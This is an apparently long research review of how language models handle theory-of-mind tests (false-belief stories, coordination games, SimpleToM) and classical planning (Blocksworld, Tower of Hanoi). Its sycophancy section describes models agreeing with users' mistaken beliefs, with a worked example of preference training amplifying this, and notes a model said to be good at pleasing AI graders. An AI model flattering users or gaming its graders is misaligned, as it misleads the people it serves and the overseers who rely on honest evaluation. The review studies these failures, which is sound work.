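If a person's beliefs are true, you can often predict what they will do from the facts alone. Psychologists therefore test theory of mind with stories in which someone believes something false. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she believes the marble is still there. Someone who answers "the box" is going by where the marble actually is. Children usually begin to get this right at about age four.

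Another kind of story uses a misleading container. A bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label, so she believes the bag contains chocolate.

Second-order stories involve beliefs about beliefs, and each further belief in the chain adds an order. Suppose Ben puts his keys in a drawer and goes into the garden. Anna moves the keys to a shelf. Ben sees this through the window, but Anna doesn't notice him. Anna thinks that Ben thinks the keys are still in the drawer, so she expects him to look there. To predict what Anna expects, a reader has to separate what she thinks Ben believes from what he actually believes.

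### The argument over GPT-3 and GPT-4

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the best language models of the time could solve such tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to Kosinski's stories made a GPT-3 model fail. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. In another, a friend she trusted had told her what was inside. The model still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average score.

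Kosinski's final paper, from 2024, used a stricter test with 40 new tasks. To pass a task, a model had to solve the false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. GPT-4 did best of the eleven models tested. It solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply to Ullman, in which he pointed out that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that the GPT-3 model failed.

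Ullman wanted to know why the model passed the original stories, and even a few failures are informative about that. A model that answers "chocolate" even when Sam can see the popcorn may also have given that answer in the original story for the wrong reason. Kosinski was right, though, that eight hand-picked failures can't give a failure rate.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the cause of these failures by changing the transparent-bag story a little at a time. Models often failed because they missed that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. So the models may have been able to reason about beliefs but lacked common sense about transparent bags, though the two are hard to separate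 because knowing that people learn things by seeing them is itself part of theory of mind.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on a wider range of tests. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* reports in its summary of the results that people and models were both nearly perfect on false beliefs, and that GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony. But the GPT models did poorly on faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 did at least as well as people on these stories, but further tests suggested that it tended to say the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story. Strachan and colleagues concluded that the GPT models did poorly because they were too cautious about committing to an answer, not because they failed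 to make the inference.

Also in 2024, Winnie Street and colleagues at Google tested models on beliefs up to the sixth order. GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near the level of adults, and GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order beliefs. But good results on belief stories didn't always extend to other social tasks. In *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers eight kinds of task, GPT-4 beat people on false beliefs but scored 75.3% across all the abilities tested, compared with 86.1% for people.

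Companies have since replaced all of these models.

### Do small changes still defeat models?

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of change. In one set, a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" contains toys. In some versions Jake can see through the box, and in others a friend has told him to ignore the label. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, all with written reasoning, and then tested Claude again with its reasoning turned off.

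The models now handled five of the seven kinds of change, including the transparent box, scoring between 85% and 100% on those five, counting half marks for partly correct answers. Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. In one story, Jake puts the toys into the box himself and then writes the misleading label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe his own label. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer.

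In the other two kinds of change, someone moves an object that is in plain view. Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu comes home and enters the room. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. All the models answered "the chest". In a version where Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. In its reasoning on the chest story, Claude wrongly called it a "classic false belief task".

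De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the room. They noticed something similar in a story where a bag of flour bursts in a kitchen and the father walks in and remarks how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered whether he was being sarcastic but decided he had not seen the mess yet.

But the wording of the flower stories may explain some of the errors. The stories include a statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, followed by a question about where he will look. A reader could take this to mean where he will look first, which would make "the chest" a reasonable answer. The researchers didn't give the stories to people, so we don't know how many would have answered "the suitcase".

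Stories with and without a false belief give clearer evidence of a habit. De Haan and colleagues reprint Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues' 2025 results for reworded Sally–Anne stories. In some of these, the character is right about where the object is.

| Model | False-belief stories correct | True-belief stories correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
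| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on stories where a character holds a false belief and much worse on stories where the belief is true, and its average stayed the same. It had become more likely to assume that the character was mistaken, without getting any better at telling the two kinds of story apart. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement. More reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since it helped o1 on true beliefs and barely changed its results on false ones.

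All of these models are more than a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may handle the flower stories too. But models still sometimes answer a more familiar version of a question, which accounted for some of the errors in Humanity's First Exam.

### Which questions about other people remain hard?

The broadest recent test is *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026). It has 8,513 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, based on 46 kinds of task, most adapted from psychology. The researchers tested 22 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max (late 2025). They asked each question five times with the options in different orders, so that a model could not score well by favouring one letter. The Llama 2 models got about half the questions right, and the best models got more than 80% right.

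Most models did well on emotions, desires and indirect language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. For instance, they could usually tell that a mother who says "You're really polite!" to an ungrateful son is being sarcastic. Average accuracy across all the models was about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

The hardest questions by far were about what someone else can see. In one, you stand at a square table with a pencil and a mouse in the near corners and a water bottle and an apple in the far ones, and you have to work out how the objects look to a person standing on your left. The median score on such questions was about 20%, no better than guessing among four options.

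GPT-5.1 also had trouble working out what people know from what they have seen or heard. In one question, a man tells the people in a room that there is treasure under a maple tree, but one of them is asleep. Another then leaves, a newcomer arrives, and the man adds that there is also treasure under a cherry tree. The model has to say who would dig where. GPT-5.1 got 62% of such questions right, compared with 96% of questions about emotions that a character is hiding, even though children learn to answer questions about hidden emotions later. Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, whereas children develop it from perception.

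That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Working out the view from another side of a table and keeping track of who was in the room both take several steps. Writing out a little reasoning greatly improved the best models' results on the step-by-step questions in Humanity's First Exam, and it might do the same here.

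The 300 questions about the table also test only a few layouts, so a model that gets one layout wrong may lose many marks. GPT-5.1 drafted most of CogToM from the researchers' examples, but it could not produce usable questions of this type. The researchers instead made them by swapping different objects into five scenes they had written.

Other low scores may partly reflect debatable questions. Models averaged about 50% on questions about people who lack one of their senses. Human annotators agreed on only 71% of the original questions of this type, and the researchers found faults in 28% in a final check. They revised or removed the faulty ones, but one published example is still odd. A man with his eyes covered smells a plate of fried ginger, and the answer marked correct is that he thinks it is ginger cola.

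### Choosing the same word without talking

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which models can't rely on a familiar story. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same list of four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. Each has to find a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players as the one the other will expect them to choose.

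In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what they know about each other. If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits them both. If the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the surgeon has no reason to look for a word they share. The tailor should realise this and choose "scalpel". The surgeon, who knows that the tailor knows the surgeon's profession, should choose it too. If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect them to ignore their own and choose "bicycle".

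Both players know exactly who has been told what. The table gives the share of games in which both chose the expected word.

| What the players know | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the other's profession | stitches | Nearly 100% | Under 50% |
| Only the tailor knows | scalpel | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither knows | bicycle | Much lower unless told to think about the other player | Near zero, or about 10–30% if told to think about the other player |

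If both players chose at random, they would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6%. When only one player had information, most models did only slightly better than that. The informed player often didn't take into account that the other player lacked this information. When neither player had information, at least one usually chose the word for its own profession, sometimes after reasoning as if the other player knew what that profession was.

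Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on 90 games each and conclude that only frontier models can handle the task. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-size frontier model in the study. Most of the others were small or medium-sized open models, so the results are weak evidence of how current models from OpenAI and Anthropic would perform. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it, since the players have to guess which words go with which professions.

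The study has no human comparison, which Rocca and colleagues leave to future work. This matters most when neither player knows anything about the other. "Bicycle" stands out as the only word unrelated to the rest, but so does "stitches", which is related to both "fabric" and "scalpel". Two players who both chose "stitches" would win the game, but the researchers would not count that as the expected answer. Without results from human players, it is hard to tell whether the models are reasoning badly or the expected answer is less obvious than it seems.

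### How models keep track of beliefs

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama 3 to see how it answers questions about beliefs. They used short stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as Bob filling a bottle with beer and Carla filling a cup with coffee. They then swapped the model's internal values between stories, as Nikankin and colleagues did with arithmetic problems.

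They found what they call a lookback mechanism. As the model reads the story, it gives each character, container and drink an internal tag that records its order of appearance. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses these two tags to look back to where they are stored together. It finds the drink's tag there, then uses that tag in a second lookback to fetch the word "beer".

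By default, the model treats Carla as not knowing what Bob did. If the story adds that Carla could see Bob, the model creates another tag linking the two characters. It then uses this tag to look up what Bob did and add it to what Carla knows. This method is close to what a person would have to do, and it would work for any names and drinks, so memorised stories can't fully explain the model's success.

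Models may not need a mechanism specific to beliefs to work out what other people believe. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B and found a group of attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between places in the text. The same pattern appeared in stories about out-of-date photographs, which have no beliefs but can show a marble in the basket after someone has moved it to the box. It also appeared in tasks without ordinary language that test aliasing, in which two names refer to the same stored value.

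The model therefore seems to solve false-belief stories partly with a general ability to notice when a record no longer matches the facts. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs. A general ability is not necessarily worse, since predicting where Sally will look only requires knowing that her record of the room is out of date. It may help less with questions about why she would hide the marble or how she would feel about losing it.

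Both studies examined open models much smaller than today's best, using simple stories that the models could already solve. The findings explain some of the successes better than they explain failures such as the flower on the suitcase.

### Do the tests measure theory of mind?

Models find longer and more complicated stories harder, but this may have little to do with reasoning about minds. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail because they lose track of events. They had a model translate each story into a starting situation and a list of actions, such as "Mary opens the fridge". An ordinary program then carried out the actions one by one, skipping any that were impossible, and recorded the situation after each. The model used this record to answer the question.

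The researchers used two benchmarks with questions about what characters believe and what they are trying to do. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| With a list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| With the program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

With the program's help, GPT-4o did better than people on one benchmark and nearly matched them on the other. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by a similar amount on MMToM-QA, from 69.4% to 90.9%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they misread stories and lose track of events, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

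Part of this conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs. The program also records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. In the story of Sally and Anne, most of the problem is working out that Sally didn't see the marble move. By tracking this, the program does some of what the tests are supposed to measure, using rules that the researchers wrote for stories of this kind.

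Of 40 wrong answers that the researchers examined, 13 came from a faulty record and 27 from faulty reasoning about a correct one. In one story, Karen opens the microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o wrongly concluded that she was looking for chips.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues made a more fundamental criticism in 2024, arguing that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". The benchmarks test what the researchers call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do. They care more about functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner's behaviour. With people, a test of prediction can stand in for a test of adaptation, because we expect someone who knows where Sally will look to use that knowledge when dealing with her. A language model may not reason consistently from one task to the next, so its success with stories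 is weaker evidence that it can adapt. Mancoridis and colleagues raise the same problem for exams in general, since a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

One reply is that a narrow test can still be useful. Doctors measure eyesight with a chart of letters, although nobody needs to read one in daily life. If a model can't say what a partner believes, its developers know at least one thing to fix. A player can also lose a game for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Rocca and colleagues found many games in which the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to choose the same word. The game score alone would not separate these failures from mistakes about what the other player knew.

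De Haan and colleagues offer another reply to critics who take failures on altered stories as proof that models have no real theory of mind. They argue that the models already had most of the necessary skill but unusual wording easily threw them off, and that training in written reasoning has made them more reliable. Claude's results with and without reasoning fit this view. The o3-mini results fit it less well, because a model that becomes more reliable should improve on questions about true beliefs as well as false ones.

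Rocca and colleagues take a middle position. They suggest that models' earlier successes may have come partly from recognising familiar kinds of story. Two of them, Street and Geoff Keeling, also worked on the 2024 study that found that models performed at adult level on questions about higher-order beliefs.

A high score on false-belief stories is good evidence that a model can answer questions about such stories, provided that the test also includes similar stories in which the belief is true. It is much weaker evidence that the model will notice what a user doesn't know, because the test questions prompt the model to consider someone's beliefs. When a user asks for directions to a shop that is closed, nothing in the request prompts the model to consider whether the user knows it is closed.

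## Do models use that understanding when they deal with people?

A model may correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to use it when predicting what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to judge whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, predict whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable.

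Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. A later version of the paper adds newer models, including GPT-5.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

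GPT-4o did far worse than guessing on the last question, so it must have been making the same mistake repeatedly. It seems to have judged people as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what the neighbour would do on "knowing or suspecting" that it held a snake. It predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, without ever considering how the neighbour could know about the snake.

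The design of the test may exaggerate the gap. The main character is unaware in every story, so "no" is always the right answer to the first question and "reasonable" is always the right answer to the last. A model that tended to answer negatively would do well on one and badly on the other without understanding either. This tendency can't explain the behaviour results, though, because there the model chooses between two actions. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent than models across the three kinds of question. This counts against another possible objection, that opening a story with mouldy crisps leads readers to expect someone to find them, because people should then make the same mistake.

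### Missing ability or unused ability?

If a model fails because it doesn't think about what Mary knows, a reminder should help. Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer to the first question into the prompt for the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then predicted behaviour correctly 96.9% of the time and judged it correctly 84.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference to either model.

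A reminder both raises the question of what Mary knows and answers it. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested these two effects separately on Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. On 200 SimpleToM questions about behaviour, Jev scored 65.0% with the story alone. Adding the question about awareness, without an answer, raised the score to 80.5%. Including Jev's own answer as well raised it to 88.5%, while including the opposite answer instead gave 75.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from raising the question. But on a larger set that included these questions, three of the four other models of this type did slightly worse with the extra question.

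Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Showing the model solved examples from related stories raised it to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%. The examples may have taught the model which kind of answer to give, because prompting it to use an ability it already had should have raised both scores. Gu and colleagues had measured 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement for the same model, so the size of the gap also depends on how a study asks and scores the questions.

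It is unclear how much the gap has narrowed in the newest models. On a subset of 891 SimpleToM questions, Chung and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 49.7%, while the much older GPT-4o-mini scored 57.7%. These scores combine different kinds of question, and neither newer model is a flagship. More reasoning may not be enough to close the gap. In Gu and colleagues' test, higher reasoning effort raised o1's accuracy on behaviour questions from 58.8% to only 60.2%. On other theory-of-mind tasks, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that higher effort made o3 and o4-mini perform worse.

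### Making someone believe something

In SimpleToM the model only reads and answers questions, but in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) it takes part in the scenario. The model receives a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and has to produce them by moving people and objects between rooms, without telling the characters anything.

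For example, the goal may be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that a laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. She doesn't see the last step, so her belief becomes false. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about beliefs.

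Six models attempted 600 tasks. Forty people did 15 of these tasks each, so each task had one human attempt. For comparison, the models also answered questions about stories in which the same beliefs had already formed, and passed a story only if they answered every question about it correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs |
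|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst of these four models at acting. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and it completed 74 tasks whose matching questions it had failed. A test with only questions would not have shown the largest difference between the models.

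False-belief tasks were harder than true-belief tasks for people and all the models, because the player has to control what a character doesn't see. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, came within two percentage points of people on true-belief tasks but completed only one of the 440 false-belief tasks.

GPT-5's lead over people is less impressive than it looks. The participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and they may have had little reason to try hard. They used a drag-and-drop screen, which Slater and colleagues introduced after people did worse than expected with a text version like the one the models used. People's results also varied less between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception. The characters were unusually easy to manage because they went wherever the player sent them and believed only what they saw.

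### Telling a partner what they need to know

The instructions in Slater and colleagues' tasks state exactly which beliefs matter, but a coworker or an assistant usually has to notice which ones matter without help. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks in a simulated house for teams of agents, usually three. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows things that the others don't and can send only a few messages. It includes only tasks that agents could complete when each had all the information, so a lack of practical skill should not explain the failures.

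Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini Pro, attempted each task three times. After each attempt, the agents answered questions about what the others knew. Juneja and colleagues emphasise the results on the harder half of the tasks. No model completed any of these tasks on all three attempts, but the models averaged 45.0% on the questions. They conclude that models can state what a partner knows but can't reliably act on it.

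That comparison sets success on all three attempts against average success on one. The next table gives both measures, averaged over the seven models.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, single attempt | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Answered the questions, single attempt | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Completed the task, all three attempts | 5.7% | 0% |
| Answered the questions, all three attempts | 6.1% | 16.4% |

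On the standard tasks, the models were no better at answering questions than at acting. The gap appears only in the hard half, which the researchers generated mostly from examples that models had failed to complete. By design, this lowered the scores for acting, but nothing similar made the questions harder. Three models also had some missing attempts, which count as failures, though the other four show the same pattern. The results are good evidence that these models coordinated badly, but weaker evidence that they understood their partners and failed to use that understanding.

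Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one case, only one agent knew the right cabinet, and it sent the number after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room that the partner couldn't enter. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it gave a user directions to a shop and mentioned only afterwards that the shop had closed.

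GPT-5 completed about 80% of the false-belief tasks when it was required to list beliefs, while its successor GPT-5.4 completed 17.5% of the standard household tasks and 3.3% of the hard ones. The two tests differ in many ways, including limits on messages and the need to rely on partners. But the gap is consistent with the reminder results, where models did much better once the task made them consider what someone knew.

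### Do higher scores help users?

Developers can train or prompt a model to do better on theory-of-mind tests. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this helps users. The researchers applied two prompting methods and two kinds of further training to Llama-3.1-8B, and three of these four methods to GPT-4o. The methods raised both models' scores on existing tests.

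In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, no method gave a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.2% without the methods and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. The methods helped somewhat in simulated counselling, where the best ones raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58. But both kinds of training lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

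Gong and colleagues then had 100 people discuss a problem of their choice, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, with several versions of one model. In each of three rounds, participants ranked the anonymous replies, and the conversation continued from the one they liked best. They ranked the unmodified GPT-4o first 21.9% of the time and the most popular version first 29.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants showed no significant preference among the versions of either model.

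The study shows that a higher test score is not enough to make a noticeable difference to users. But both models date from 2024 and the improvements were small, so better social reasoning could still be useful. The user study also measured which reply people liked, and people may like a reply that misreads their situation.

### Working out what a user wants

A request rarely states everything that matters. Someone who asks for a shorter report may want fewer words or fewer topics, and the right choice depends on who will read the report. To choose well, a model has to infer the purpose of the request, or notice that it can't and ask.

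Complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this remains a weakness even in a model that solves very hard problems. Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in November 2026, reports that most were negative and that the model often went beyond what users had asked for. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reports that early testers complained about unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks the model ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

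These reports are informal, and dissatisfied users are more likely to post. A loop or an early stop can also have causes other than misunderstanding the user. Some evidence favours the model. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx test of professional work, compared with 9.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Asking permission is useful, but it is different from asking what someone meant, and a model can get permission for a plan that answers the wrong question.

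A controlled test would use pairs of requests, one complete and one missing a detail that changes the correct result. A simulated user would know the detail and supply it if the model asked. A good assistant would ask about the incomplete request and carry out the complete one without asking. The test needs both because a model that always asked would score well on a test of only incomplete requests but would be tiresome to use.

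### Agreeing with the user

Sometimes a model correctly identifies a user's opinion and then agrees with it when it should not, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on people's preferences can cause this, because raters may prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them.

Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correct one 60% of the time. A standard way to turn such choices into scores, written r, is:

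P(agreeing answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_agree − r_correct))

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into an almost constant habit in the model. A 60% preference for agreeing corresponds to a difference in scores of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and in the ideal case a common method multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), where β controls how close the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to agree or correct at the start and β is 0.1, it will agree about 98% of the time after training.

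OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that limited flattery. Replacing people with AI graders still rewards the model for pleasing whoever grades it. Mowshowitz complains of a similar failure in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says is good at pleasing AI graders.

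A sycophantic model may understand what users believe, since it has to work out what they think before it can agree with them, but it uses that understanding badly. People who ask whether their business plan will work usually want to hear about a fatal flaw, even if they would enjoy a "yes" more. A model that says "yes" to a flawed plan has correctly predicted their immediate reaction but misjudged what they needed.

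Current models can also abandon a correct judgement when a prompt contradicts it. Yeadon and colleagues found that models checking answers to physics questions often did this when given a wrong answer as the correct reference answer. This doesn't measure sycophancy alone, because a model has some reason to trust a reference answer. Researchers could measure sycophancy directly by presenting the same wrong answer as the user's opinion and counting how often the models still accept it.

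## Can models make a correct plan?

To do what a user wants, a model often has to work out a series of steps. Researchers test the simplest form of this ability with classical planning, where the task is to find a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a fully described start to a stated goal. Nothing unexpected happens, so a program can check a plan without anyone carrying it out. As late as mid-2024, leading language models failed on many problems that involved rearranging only three to five toy blocks. Since then, a Google model has solved more competition-level problems than any of three leading planning programs in the same test. It still fails on about a third of them, and researchers disagree about how far models should plan without outside software to check the result.

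### A problem with three blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a hand moves blocks on a table one at a time. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, so B and C are clear at the start and A is not.

A planner represents the current state as a list of facts like these. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can do it, and effects, which change the list.

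| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is not clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

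A correct plan starts by unstacking C from A and putting C on the table. It then builds the tower from the bottom up: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. An obvious but incorrect plan uses only those last four steps. It reads well and puts the blocks in the right order, and its first two actions are legal, but the third is not because C is still on top of A. By then B is on C as well, so the hand has to take B off again before it can move C and reach A.

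Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions. Finding one can take much more work, because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. In Blocksworld, three blocks can form 13 different sets of towers, five can form 501 and ten about 59 million. A planner can avoid this search by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This always works, though the plan may be longer than necessary.

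### PlanBench and its disguised version

A model that produces a sensible plan for a birthday party may have planned it or recalled similar plans from its training text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses formal problems, including 600 in Blocksworld with three to five blocks. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced a working plan for 34.3% of them. It correctly predicted the state after a series of actions 31.8% of the time, so it was no better at following a plan than at making one.

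PlanBench also has a disguised version of Blocksworld with the same rules but different names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and instead of one block being on another, one object "craves" another. The new names don't affect a planning program, which uses only the rules, but they greatly affected language models' results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The table gives the paper's results for prompts without a solved example.

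| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

A model that worked from the stated rules should have solved some of the disguised problems, although people would probably find them harder too, because words like "feast" are distracting. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a key that translated every term back into blocks and hands, it still solved only 10%. The older models must have relied heavily on familiar wording, and perhaps on Blocksworld plans in their training text.

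OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out working before it answers, was the first model to do well on the disguised version. It still solved 37% of the problems when the researchers replaced the names with random strings, which it can't have seen before. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap on delivery problems with trucks and planes, where o1-preview solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones.

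o1-preview was less successful on larger problems, solving 24% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible and produced full but incorrect plans for 54.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

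In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models that write out their reasoning had a more basic limit. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

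To move n disks, you move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves M is therefore:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767. The method can be stated in one sentence for any number of disks, but each added disk about doubles the number of moves. A model can therefore fail because it lacks the method or because it makes a mistake in tracking the steps while carrying it out.

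The Apple researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, usually making 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning did about as well as those with it, or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, models failed at about the same size as before. They concluded that the models had not learned to solve planning problems in general.

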